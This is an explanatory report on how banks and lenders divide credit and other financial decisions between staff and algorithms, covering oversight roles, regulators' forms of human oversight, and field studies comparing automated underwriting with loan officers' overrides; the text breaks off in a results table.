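# How financial institutions divide decisions between people and algorithms

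## How can a financial decision be divided between people and an algorithm?

Financial institutions use algorithms in deciding whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim, buy a share, stop a card payment or report a customer to the authorities. Some are scoring formulas like those lenders have used for decades. Others are machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from past data, or generative models that read and write text. The output is usually a score, a ranking or a proposed decision. An algorithm that produces any of these is a recommender, whether or not a person must approve the result.

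The share of the work left to people varies widely. A credit analyst may treat a score as one piece of evidence among many and decide for herself. A trading program may send thousands of orders within limits a manager set in advance, without anyone reviewing each one. Most arrangements fall between these two, and a single decision often passes through several of them before it is final.

Combining people with an algorithm creates new weaknesses. A person who works with an algorithm's recommendations may trust them too much, and may slowly lose the skill needed to check them. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, therefore calls it short-sighted to expect that a firm can simply add human strengths, such as reasoning and a sense of context, to the speed and consistency of machines. Much depends on where in the process the person is involved and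 what she can see and do at that point.

### A small-business loan, step by step

Suppose a bakery asks its bank for £50,000 to open a second shop. The steps in this example are ordinary ones.

The owner fills in an application, and the bank looks up repayment history, account turnover and tax filings. This is hard information, which a bank can easily record as numbers or categories. The loan officer, who deals with the borrower, may also visit the shop. There she gathers mostly soft information, which is difficult to codify, such as an impression of the business's prospects. In this case, the accounts show a bad year, but the officer knows that roadworks closed the street for four months, and she thinks the regular customers are coming back. Some soft information can become hard. If the bank adds a field for "temporary loss of access", the roadworks become hard information, but the officer's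 impression of the regular customers remains soft. She has not made a decision at this stage, but every later step relies on the record she creates.

The recommender then turns the record into a score, in this case a 14% chance of default. Banks use decision trees, neural networks and other models for this, some built in-house and some supplied by outside firms, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), guidance from the body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. People don't normally adjust an individual applicant's score. Their main influence comes months earlier, when developers choose the data and a model validator tests the model before the bank relies on it.

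Somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn a score into a recommendation. Let *p* be the chance of default, *g* the bank's gain if the borrower repays and *l* its loss if the borrower defaults. The expected profit on the loan is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*, which is positive only when *p* is below the break-even point, *g*/(*g* + *l*). If the bank would gain £4,000 or lose £30,000 on the bakery's loan, the break-even point is 4,000/34,000, or about 11.8%. At a 14% chance of default, the recommendation is to refuse. The arithmetic is mechanical, but people supply the figures for gain and loss, and a senior manager may want a stricter cut-off than break-even because the bank already holds many loans to shops.

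A lender can wrongly approve someone who then defaults or wrongly reject someone who would have repaid. In the example, one wrong approval uses up the profit on seven and a half good loans, which helps to explain why lenders fear wrong approvals more. The bank also sees every default on its own books but rarely learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so it can refuse too many people for years with little evidence of the mistake in its records.

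The bank has the widest choice at the decision itself. It can require the loan officer to approve or refuse every case. If the roadworks lead her to believe that the true chance of default is 9%, rather than the model's 14%, the expected result of lending rises from a loss of £760 to a gain of £940, and she may depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. Her estimate is not necessarily more accurate than the model's. Or the bank can let the system decide the clear cases and send her only those with scores between, say, 8% and 16%. A rule under which a model passes a case to a person instead of deciding it is called a deferral. Or the system can decide every case without using the officer's knowledge of the street.

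If the answer is yes, a compliance reviewer, who checks that the bank obeys the law, may verify the owner's identity and the destination of the funds before the bank sends the payment. This is the last point at which the bank can easily stop, since recovering £50,000 is much harder than withholding it.

Monitoring then continues for the life of the loan. It covers both the bakery and the recommender, and the two tasks are easy to confuse. A system may flag a missed payment or a falling balance at the bakery, and the loan officer then calls the owner. If the recommender gives a group of borrowers a 5% chance of default and 14% of them default, something is wrong with the model, and attending to individual borrowers won't fix it.

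A bank can let applicants appeal to a person when an algorithm refuses them a loan. That person needs the facts behind the refusal and the authority to change it. Otherwise, the appeal will only repeat the algorithm's score. Appeals only catch wrong refusals, since applicants don't appeal when they get a loan. The bank has to find wrong approvals through monitoring.

### Four roles and the people who fill them

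The bakery's loan gave people quite different kinds of work to do. Four roles cover most of it.

In decision support, a person decides each case and uses an algorithm's recommendation as one input. A loan officer does this when she weighs the algorithm's score against what she saw in the applicant's shop. An investment analyst does it when he studies a company that a model has ranked highly, and a compliance reviewer does it when she decides whether to report a flagged payment.

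Strategic evaluation means judging aims, assumptions and whole portfolios, such as whether the bank should lend to food shops at all, or whether the default model is based on interest rates that no longer hold. These questions go to senior managers and, for the largest ones, to the board of directors. Managers sometimes respond with an overlay, a documented adjustment to a model's output across a whole portfolio. For instance, they may raise every estimated default rate in one industry after a shock that the training data did not contain.

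Someone also has to oversee the system by watching how it performs over many cases. A model validator compares predictions with results, and a trader watches how an execution algorithm affects the price. Finally, intervention means stopping or reversing what the system does. For example, the trader can switch the algorithm off, or a manager can suspend automatic approvals and reopen recent refusals.

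One employee may hold several of these roles, but each requires different information. A loan officer reviewing one bakery's application cannot tell that the recommender is refusing twice as many bakeries as it did last year. The validator can see that pattern but does not know about the roadworks. So if a firm worried about its model adds another approver to each file, it strengthens decision support but does not improve oversight.

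Scholars have also proposed more detailed lists of roles. Züger and colleagues start from nine that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof described and add the handling of special cases from their own work on lending, which fits the bakery well. Some of Crootof's roles have little to do with better decisions. For example, a person may be there to slow the process down or to take the blame when it fails. The four broader roles are enough for comparing arrangements, as long as one remembers that a firm may have put a person in the process for reasons other than accuracy.

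Large financial firms fit algorithms into the "three lines of defence", a scheme for dividing responsibility for risk that they already used before AI became common. The first line is the business units that take and own the risk, including loan officers, traders, their managers and usually the developers of the models they use. The second line is risk management and compliance, which sets limits and challenges the first line. It normally includes model validators and many compliance reviewers. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs. It reports to the board so that the managers whose work it examines cannot suppress its findings. The scheme keeps these roles separate so that, for example, someone who earns a bonus from new loans should not also certify the model that approves them. The Financial Stability Board applies the same idea to AI when it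 describes firms that have staff monitor live systems they did not help design.

In practice, firms often spread responsibility for AI across several people or bodies. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 72% made executive leadership accountable for AI systems and their outputs, 64% named developers and data science teams, and 57% named the business users. Most firms reported three or more accountable persons or bodies. This may reflect a sensible division of responsibility, or it may mean that each party expects another to notice problems. The survey results don't show which is the case.

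### Six forms of human oversight

The Financial Stability Board's guidance provides terms for these arrangements. The Board published the text for consultation in June 2026, and the trade press covered the resulting guidance in October, including in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The guidance contains twelve non-binding practices, which the Board describes as a menu. In the June text, the practice on human oversight lists six common forms. The table shows the role or roles that each form mainly serves.

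| Form | What people do | Financial example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision before it takes effect | A claims handler approves each health-insurance claim | Decision support |
| AI-in-the-loop | Use AI to help them monitor other AI systems, and stay in control | A validator responds to automated alerts about a credit model's accuracy | Oversight |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when alerted, while the system acts by itself | Staff take over from a bank's chatbot when a customer becomes frustrated | Oversight, then intervention |
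| Human-in-command | Set the system's limits and degree of autonomy, without reviewing single decisions | Senior managers cap the size of loan that a system may grant alone | Strategic evaluation |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | A trading desk disables an algorithm | Intervention |
| Contestability | Hear a customer's appeal and provide redress | A bank reconsiders a loan refusal that the applicant thinks was biased | Intervention |

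Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command differ in how closely people follow individual decisions, but a kill switch is a piece of equipment, and contestability is a process that a customer starts. The table therefore doesn't rank its six entries from more human control to less. A bank considering the bakery's loan could use all six. Managers could cap automatic approvals at £25,000, so that an officer must approve this loan. Smaller loans could go through automatically, with staff alerted to unusual cases. A second system could monitor the first for falling accuracy, the head of lending could suspend the system, and an owner who was refused a loan could appeal.

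The Board suggests human-in-the-loop where accuracy matters more than speed, and asks firms to weigh the stakes, the technical possibilities and the cost of staff. The volume of decisions usually rules it out. Züger and colleagues recount that the European Commission defined the term as human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, then called such intervention "neither possible nor desirable". They want a wider definition that includes anybody whose work significantly affects the quality of the decisions, including people who build and revise the system. The bakery's loan would then have a human in the loop even if no officer opened the file. The wider definition is a useful reminder of how much people decide in advance, but it also makes it easier for a firm to claim human involvement. Under the narrow definition, an outsider can check the claim by finding out whether a person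 approved the decision.

AI-in-the-loop uses a monitoring system to flag problems, so a small team can watch many systems. The Financial Stability Board therefore expects firms to need it as they add more of them. But the team sees only what the monitoring system flags, so people will probably miss any fault that it misses. A kill switch, as the Board describes it, can range from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from automatic to human operation. For a lender, the handover means sending every application to loan officers, which works only if the bank still employs enough of them and they still remember how to judge a loan without a score.

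The list covers little of strategic evaluation. Human-in-command covers the limits that managers place on a system, but none of the six forms covers an investment committee that doubts a model's assumptions about the next recession. The Board addresses some of this in its governance practices, under which directors and senior managers set the overall approach to AI and keep it in line with the firm's strategy and risk appetite.

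### How a person and a model mislead each other

Even a person placed at the right point in the process can misjudge when to follow the algorithm. If the loan officer knows from the roadworks that the recommendation to refuse is wrong, but defers to the score and refuses anyway, she shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. If she instead approves a loan that the recommender was right to reject, because she likes the owner and distrusts computers, she shows algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is better than one's own judgement.

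Both definitions depend on whether the recommendation was correct, which makes the two tendencies hard to spot from outside. It isn't bias to accept a good recommendation or reject a bad one. If the officers in one branch follow 97% of recommendations, they may be deferring blindly, or the recommendations may be excellent. To tell which, the bank needs to know how the loans turned out, but it usually doesn't know how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

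Rubber-stamping occurs when a person routinely approves recommendations without examining them. An officer with one afternoon to clear ninety files will do this for most of them, whatever she thinks of the model. Züger and colleagues list workload, stress and fatigue among the factors that designers of these processes tend to neglect. They also note that a firm may gain legally from including a person in the process even when that person cannot influence the result. Europe's highest court has since limited this advantage.

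Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or is used wrongly. These two problems need different remedies. If a model that predicts loan defaults has a coding error, a validator may find it by testing. But if a sales team starts using a sound model of established shops on start-ups, testing the model on established shops won't reveal the misuse, so somebody has to notice what the team is doing. A faulty recommender can also do more damage than a loan officer with poor judgement, because it repeats the same mistake on every application it handles until a person finds it, while the officer affects only the bank's business with her own customers.

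### How much of finance runs without a person

The newest official survey of AI use, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published on 26 October 2026 as the successor to their 2024 survey. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of the 196 firms that responded were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned that the mix of respondents and the scope of the survey had changed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

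Financial firms often use AI without automating decisions. In the Bank of England and FCA survey of 2024, which covered AI systems of every kind, firms said that 55% of their AI use cases involved some degree of automated decision-making and 45% involved none. The regulators classed 24% of the 55% as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions alone but is designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, that is about 13% of all use cases. Only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous. The autonomy figures that DIGIT reported from 2026 cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Broadly autonomous agents were also rare, at 2%, but that is a share of firms rather than of use cases.

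The survey classed only two per cent of systems as fully autonomous, but it counted systems rather than decisions. A credit model that settles a million applications a year is one use case, and so is a tool that summarises meetings for the legal department. The fully autonomous systems could therefore make a tiny or a large share of the decisions that affect customers.

Generative AI now makes up 56% of reported systems, and operations and IT is the largest area of use, at about 31%. In 2026, firms rated only around 7% of their systems as highly material (important to the business or its customers), down from 16% two years earlier. The number of highly material systems rose over the same period (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*), so their share fell because firms had added so many minor tools. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all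 the systems, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer.

Financial institutions are probably still cautious about letting AI make core decisions. The Financial Stability Board finds that banks are adopting AI quickly in operations and risk management, but more slowly where it would make central financial decisions in the front office, partly because such systems are hard to explain. However, the FCA's *The Mills Review*, which looked ahead to 2030, describes firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

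Outside suppliers complicate all four roles. Third-party AI was part of 53% of the highly material systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Wraight reported that only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the third-party systems they used, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. When a firm cannot get enough information from a supplier, the Financial Stability Board's fallback measures include closer human oversight, at least for a time. This means the closest oversight goes to the systems that people understand least, and the Board concedes that such measures are second best.

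## How do lending algorithms perform with no person in the decision?

The best evidence on fully automated lending comes from car loans in the United States. One large lender ran an algorithm alongside its own staff for several years, and the algorithm did better than the staff. A later study of the same market found that automated lending did worse once the COVID-19 pandemic began, but its estimates are much less certain.

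### The car-loan experiment

Most Americans who borrow to buy a car never deal with the lender. The dealer sends the application to several finance companies, and each may bid for the loan. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms, has to judge the borrower's risk and offer terms good enough to win the loan.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. A random draw gave each application an even chance of going to the algorithm or to a person, and no underwriter took part in the algorithm's decisions. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans, which the study follows until July 2019. Most borrowers were subprime, meaning they had weak credit records, and they paid about 19% interest on average.

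Lenders that automate often attract different customers from lenders that don't, so comparing their default rates would mix the effect of the algorithm with differences in customers. The random draw avoids this problem because applicants for both the algorithm and the underwriters came from the same pool in the same months.

The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested, and the algorithm's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative improvement of 10.2%. The default rate was about 21.9% for the algorithm's loans and 23.5% for the underwriters', a relative reduction of 6.8%. The algorithm's loans defaulted less often even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher, which made them harder to repay. The algorithm made about half of the loans, so its better results did not come from lending much less.

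About two-fifths of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues used their own default model to estimate the remaining payments. This could have biased the result, but probably not by much. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose original terms had ended, the algorithm's lead in profit was 2.5 points.

The algorithm was simple by present standards. It was an equation that weighted facts such as the borrower's credit score and income. The weights came from a regression, a standard method for estimating how each factor relates to an outcome. The underwriters worked from a guideline that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, with one interest rate for each tier. They therefore quoted the same rate to the safest and the riskiest borrower in a tier, while the equation could distinguish between them. Some of the underwriters' disadvantage may have come from this guideline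 rather than their judgement.

### Where the underwriters fell behind

The underwriters in the experiment did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but their results worsened as loans became more complex, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This contradicts the argument, often made for human underwriting, that a person can make sense of a messy file. Jansen and colleagues called a loan complex if its outcome was hard to predict, measured by a model's errors on similar loans from before the experiment. A rougher split by credit score and debt shows a similar pattern. The algorithm's profit lead was 5.3 points among borrowers with low scores and high debts relative to income, and 2.6 points among those with high scores and low debts.

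The underwriters also had reasons to make loans that were bad for their employer. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. If a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more, which made the loan harder to win. She could bid competitively and still follow the rules by keeping the loan just below that limit.

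As expected, human-approved loans clustered just below 125%, and they went to riskier borrowers. The algorithm's lead in profit was 7.5 points on loans just below that line, compared with 2.3 points on other loans near it. The algorithm's loans just below the line were also about 8 points less likely to default within three years.

Overload and bad incentives need different remedies, and a lender can fix bad incentives by changing how it pays people, without automating anything. Indarte points out that the experiment may not separate the two problems, because complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. If so, part of the gap on complex loans reflects the underwriters' pay rather than their ability. The 10.2% figure therefore compares the algorithm with these underwriters, under this pay scheme and guideline, and the gap might have been smaller with a better-run team.

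### How loan officers use the facts in front of them

In an earlier study of small-business lending in China, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2022) looked more closely at the officers' reasoning. The study used records from a lender that made unsecured loans averaging about $8,000 between 2011 and 2015. All borrowers paid nearly the same interest rate, so after approving a loan, an officer mainly had to choose its size. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random and gave the officers no algorithmic score. Liu could see all the hard information that each officer saw.

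In the 2020 version of the paper, Liu trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment on one part of the records and tested it on the rest. The model only redistributed the loan sizes that the officers had granted in a given month, giving the largest loans to the borrowers it predicted were most likely to repay. The simulated profit was 21.5% of the money lent, against 15.6% for the officers' actual decisions. The model still did better when Liu trained it on only one officer's past cases, so its advantage did not come simply from having more data. But no borrower received a loan on the model's terms, so this is weaker evidence than the car-loan experiment.

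Liu then built a separate model to imitate each of the 28 officers. The model that predicted repayment used 147 of the 205 available variables, while each officer's decisions reflected only 25 to 56. The officers also combined those variables in a mostly linear way, adding up points for and against the borrower. Linear formulas accounted for 83% to 92% of the variation in the officers' use of hard information, but only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. The rest of the variation in that model's predictions came from curved relationships and combinations of variables that a sum misses. For example, a degree may be very informative about a borrower in one industry and barely informative in another.

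The officers also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a very large drop in cash flow. Such figures are a real warning, since 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted had at least one extremely poor accounting figure, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. But the officers cut these borrowers' loans by more than the risk justified, and the more experienced officers were no better.

However, alarming figures also prompted the officers to investigate. They could telephone a borrower or study photographs of the premises, and the soft information they gathered predicted repayment better when the accounts contained an alarming figure. The reaction that distorted the officers' arithmetic therefore seems to have also helped them choose which borrowers to investigate. Liu could not observe the soft information directly, and inferred it from the part of each decision that the recorded facts didn't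 explain.

One of Liu's results seems to conflict with the American car-loan experiment, in which a regression equation beat the people. When Liu replaced the machine-learning model with an ordinary linear regression, the simulated profit was only 13.5%, lower than the officers' own. Differences between the settings could explain this. Liu's officers could question borrowers and earned bonuses that depended on the revenue from their loans, while the car underwriters never met the borrower and earned a fee for each contract. A simple formula may be enough to beat people who have little extra information and poor incentives, but a lender whose officers investigate borrowers closely may need a better model.

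### Automated car lending during the pandemic

The car-loan experiment ended before the pandemic. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines the period that followed, using records of American car loans that lenders had bundled and sold to investors. The records include whether a computer or a person approved each loan.

The loans were not randomly assigned to automated or manual decisions, so Khoei used credit-score cut-offs to approximate random assignment. The finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen approved applicants automatically more often when their credit scores were higher, and the share jumped at 720 at Nissan and at 660 and 700 at Volkswagen. At Nissan, an applicant who scores 721 is much like one who scores 719, but is noticeably more likely to get an automated decision. Comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design. Khoei then compared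 the gap between automated and manual loans before and after the pandemic began. This step, known as difference-in-differences, removes any gap that was there all along.

Near the cut-offs, loans decided by the two methods had similar default rates before the pandemic, but the automated loans did worse afterwards. The pre-pandemic result fits the earlier experiment, in which people and the algorithm performed alike on low-risk loans. Khoei also compared lenders that relied almost entirely on automation with lenders that used both methods, in a sample of about 4.5 million new-car loans made from 2018 to 2022. The table gives the increase in default associated with automation in each comparison.

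| Time since the loan began | Increase near the cut-offs | Increase at fully automated lenders | Average default rate near the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 1.2 points | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.9 points | 1.4% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.6 points | 2.7% |

The size of the estimates near the cut-offs is hard to trust. An increase of 14.3 percentage points is about five times the average default rate in the same sample. The method can produce such large numbers because crossing a cut-off changed the route of only a few applicants. In the pandemic period, it raised the chance of an automated decision by about 5.6 points. The method divides the difference in default rates between the two sides by this change, so a difference of only about 0.8 points becomes an effect of roughly 14 points. The division also magnifies any random error. Khoei's figures imply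 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 26 points. They support the conclusion that automated loans did worse, but don't establish precisely how much worse.

The size of the increases at fully automated lenders is more believable, but those lenders had less risky borrowers. Before the pandemic, 2.2% of their loans defaulted within three years, compared with 8.3% at the mixed lenders. Government relief payments may have helped the mixed lenders' riskier borrowers most, which would make the automated lenders look worse by comparison. Khoei adjusts for credit score and income in each period, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

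Khoei's explanation is that people became more cautious and the automated systems did not. After the pandemic began, the size of automated loans relative to the car's value rose compared with manual loans. Interest rates on automated loans also rose by about 3.3 points relative to manual ones, and the higher rates could themselves have caused some defaults. *Essays in Consumer Credit Markets*, a later dissertation by the same researcher (Najafzadeh Khoei, 2026), estimates that each extra point of interest raises the default rate on car loans by 0.41 points. The higher rates would then account for less than 1.5 of the 14.3 points.

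There is some indirect evidence that lenders judge risk more carefully in bad times. Howes and Weitzner (2025), in *Bank Information Production Over the Business Cycle*, found that American banks' private risk assessments of corporate loans became more accurate as local economic conditions worsened. But a corporate loan is usually large enough to justify much more attention than a car loan.

### How a model fails when conditions change

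A default model uses past repayment records to estimate how often borrowers with certain characteristics will fail to repay. It becomes inaccurate if those characteristics no longer indicate the same risk. Khoei notes that during the pandemic, relief payments and rules that let borrowers postpone payments raised many credit scores, although the borrowers' prospects had not improved. A score of 720 in late 2020 could describe a riskier person than the same score in 2018. The link between a borrower's circumstances and default can also change. Restaurant jobs, for example, suddenly became much less secure, and a model with no data on the borrower's industry could not account for that.

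Suppose the bakery's bank gains £4,000 on a good loan and loses £30,000 on a bad one. Its system automatically approves loans to a group of shops that the model gives an 8% chance of default, and the bank expects to make £1,280 on each. If a lockdown raises the true chance of default to 14%, the bank should expect to lose £760 on each, but the model's scores don't change, so the system keeps approving the loans.

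A bank may not notice that its model is misjudging borrowers until they start missing payments months later, and its developers need data on those missed payments to retrain the model. In Khoei's data, the performance gap between automated and manual loans narrowed in the third year of the pandemic. Khoei attributes this to retraining, which is plausible, but the loan records don't show when lenders changed their models.

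Lenders may cut back when they no longer trust their models. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) studies an online platform for small-business loans in March 2020. Demand for loans doubled from its pre-pandemic level, yet most lenders on the platform sharply cut or halted their lending. The paper attributes this to models calibrated to different economic conditions. An earlier draft emphasised the lenders' own shortage of funds, and both could have contributed. The harm fell on businesses that could not borrow, so a study of default rates would miss it.

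A model can also overpredict defaults in a crisis. Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, found that the default rate on car loans became less sensitive to unemployment in both the global financial crisis and the pandemic recession. A model built on the older, stronger link would have predicted too many defaults when unemployment jumped. Their work concerns forecasts of losses on existing loans, but a lender that used such a forecast to set its approval cut-off would have turned away people who would have repaid.

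Lenders could keep people in reserve as a protection, but it is hard to add more quickly. The share of car loans that went through automated systems barely changed between 2018 and 2022. Khoei suggests that existing underwriters were already busy and that new ones take a long time to train. Lenders can also try to repair their models faster. In *Model Risk Under CECL*, a paper on forecasting loan losses under American accounting rules, Canals-Cerda (2026) argues that lenders can build and deploy many alternative models quickly, even for portfolios of tens of millions of loans. This still requires people, but they work on the models rather than on individual applications.

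### What the comparisons leave out

The American experiment began with two million applications, but it could measure profit and default only on the loans that the lender made. If the algorithm refused many people who would have repaid, its profit per loan would look just as good. Liu's simulation has a similar gap, because the model could only change the size of loans that officers had already approved. Neither study measures how often the algorithm rejects applicants who would have repaid, and lenders face the same problem when they judge their own staff. A higher average profit also does not show that an algorithm treats different groups of borrowers fairly.

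Car lending also gives people little chance to use soft information, since the underwriter mostly works from the same file as the algorithm. Indarte asks whether an algorithm would do as well in small-business lending, where a visit or a conversation may reveal more. Liu's results suggest that soft information has value, and *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) found that small-business loan officers who worked with an AI recommendation added more profit when they used soft information. But *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found that relying on it led to worse loans when officers at a large American credit union were busy.

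The profit figures in the car-loan experiment include borrowers' payments and the cost of acquiring the loans, but not salaries or the cost of building the system. For a lender with enough loans to spread that cost across, the advantage of automation was probably larger than 10.2%.

Lenders now have far more flexible models than the equation in that experiment. Liu's results suggest that the extra flexibility can help a lot in normal times, but it does not guarantee accurate predictions. Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lender and found that its risk estimates were miscalibrated, meaning that they did not match how borrowers repaid. A more flexible model may also rely on patterns that disappear in the next crisis. Khoei's data are not enough to test this, because they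 include whether a lender automated a decision but not what kind of model it used.

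## When does a loan officer's override improve the decision?

Many lenders that use an algorithm to recommend loan decisions still let loan officers override it. Wrong overrides cost the lender money, as does the time officers spend reviewing cases they don't override, so occasionally being right isn't enough. Field studies have found that some overrides raised profit and others lowered it, sometimes at the same lender.

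### How often the officer has to be right

Suppose a correct override earns the lender *b*, a wrong one costs it *c*, and a share *p* of overrides are correct. The average override then earns *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* is £400 and *c* is £600, officers must be right in more than 60% of their overrides for the lender to gain on average.

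The 60% break-even share leaves out the cost of review. If officers read 1,000 cases at £5 each and override 50 of them, the review costs £5,000, or £100 per override. The average override must earn at least £100 to cover this, which raises the break-even share to 70%. Officers who are right 65% of the time would earn the lender £2,500 through their overrides, only half the cost of the review.

The result depends heavily on how many cases officers read for each one they change. If they override only 12 of the 1,000, review costs about £417 per override, which is more than a correct override gains, so the lender loses money even if every override is correct. If the lender instead sends them only 200 cases and they make the same 50 overrides, the review cost falls to £20 per override and the break-even share falls to 62%.

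How often an officer must be right also depends on the direction of the override. On the bakery's loan, the bank would lose £30,000 from a default and earn £4,000 from repayment. An officer who approves such loans against the recommendation must therefore be right more than 88% of the time for her overrides to benefit the bank. If she refuses loans that the recommender would approve, she avoids the larger loss when she is right and gives up the smaller gain when she is wrong, so she needs to be right only about 12% of the time.

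A high success rate can therefore mislead. Among applicants with a 14% chance of default, 86% would repay. An officer who approved some of them at random would be right 86% of the time, and the bank would still lose money. The officer's overrides can make money only if she can tell which of these applicants are more likely to repay.

### Where people know more than the model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment from the winter of 2018–19 that tested whether more freedom to override helps. The lenders were suppliers giving trade credit, which means they delivered goods and let the customer pay later. The paper studied 428 of these lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers on Credit2B, a credit-scoring platform. Credit2B uses a neural network to predict whether a customer will pay on time, then turns that prediction into a recommended credit line. The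 average lender had more than 7,000 borrowers, too many to study closely.

The platform gave about half of the lenders, chosen at random, a slider for each borrower. The slider started at the recommended credit line, and lenders could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the borrower. The other lenders saw only the recommended credit line but could still depart from it within their employers' rules, so the experiment compares more discretion with less rather than people with an algorithm.

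After lenders got the slider, the gap between the recommended credit line and the amount they lent grew by about 18 percentage points more than at other lenders. Their total lending didn't change. They seem to have made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, which moved credit from the safest borrowers to some with lower scores.

Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more at the lenders with the slider, by the paper's estimate. The gain was concentrated among private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. Among listed companies, and private ones that used social media, the lenders without the slider did about as well. A model has little data on a company that publishes no financial accounts and has little online presence, but a supplier's staff may speak to the owner every week. The platform's files contain some of what they hear, such as a rumour that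 a borrower had lost its largest customer. Lenders had commented on 18% of the borrowers for whom they departed most from the recommendation, compared with 6% of the rest.

More discretion increased credit risk where many suppliers competed for the same customer. Lenders with the slider also received an estimated 68% more sales orders, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about twice that. Costello and colleagues suggest that these lenders accepted extra risk to win business. That is plausible, but the order figures cover each lender as a whole, so we can't tell whether the extra orders came from the contested customers. If they did, some overrides that look like mistakes when judged by payment records were good decisions, because the model predicted only late payment and a supplier also profits from the goods it sells.

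The study also covered only two months, and most of its "defaults" were bills up to 30 days overdue, so it is weak evidence about eventual losses. The researchers did not register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare, which makes it more likely that some of the differences between groups arose by chance.

A more recent study suggests that people can improve on a model even without a relationship with the borrower. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses loans from 2007 to 2020 on LendingClub, a large American platform where individuals could fund each other's loans. An algorithm set the interest rate, and the platform randomly chose some borrowers to verify, which gave staff a chance to review the result. The researchers matched borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and compared those whom staff had verified with those they had not.

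The verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's own rates. Higher rates can themselves cause defaults, which would make the reviewers look more perceptive than they were. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to try to tell whether the reviewers had detected risk or created it by raising rates, and concluded that they had mostly detected it.

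The researchers attribute the result to reviewers interpreting the same information differently from the algorithm. But verification normally means checking what a borrower has declared, so the reviewers may also have learned something new. The researchers acknowledge that part of the increase may have been caution. If so, some borrowers paid more than their risk justified. The study measures default, not profit, so the reviews could have improved the predictions without covering their cost.

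### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* follows a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province. Loan officers made the lender's decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided every application alone from 2021. In mid-2023, the lender hired experienced officers from other institutions to make the final decision on the system's recommendations. It made the change for two reasons. A new 24% cap on its interest rates limited how much the system could charge risky borrowers, and competition pushed the lender towards a broader range of small businesses, where it expected soft information to matter more.

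The recommender uses more than 20,000 variables to propose whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then assigns the application at random to a loan officer. She meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the customer officer, the employee who prepared the application. The loan officer then sets the final terms and must record her reasons.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers often overrode the recommender, which had proposed refusing 61% of these loans. On average, they also lent 27% more than it proposed, at lower interest rates and for eight months longer.

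The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions earned more than the recommendations would have, by an average of 0.209% of the amount lent. But the officers' changes lowered the profit on about 43% of the loans. After the researchers limited the most extreme values, the effects ranged from a loss of 23.6% of the amount lent to a gain of 11.4%. Since at most 57% of the changes helped and the average effect was still positive, the average loss from a harmful change was at most about 1.3 times the average gain from a helpful one.

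The officers' notes show some of what they learned in the meetings. One officer wrote that a borrower's debts had risen because of building work that was now finished. Another thought that a borrower's son would help repay the loan if necessary. Research assistants labelled 2,000 notes by topic, and the researchers used these to train a language model that labelled the rest.

The table shows how the officers' estimated contribution to profit differed when each condition held, in percentage points of the amount lent. An asterisk marks a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In July 2024, the lender changed how it evaluated its officers, so the table also gives figures for each half of the year.

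| Condition | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer wrote a long note | +0.37 | +0.26* | +0.48 |
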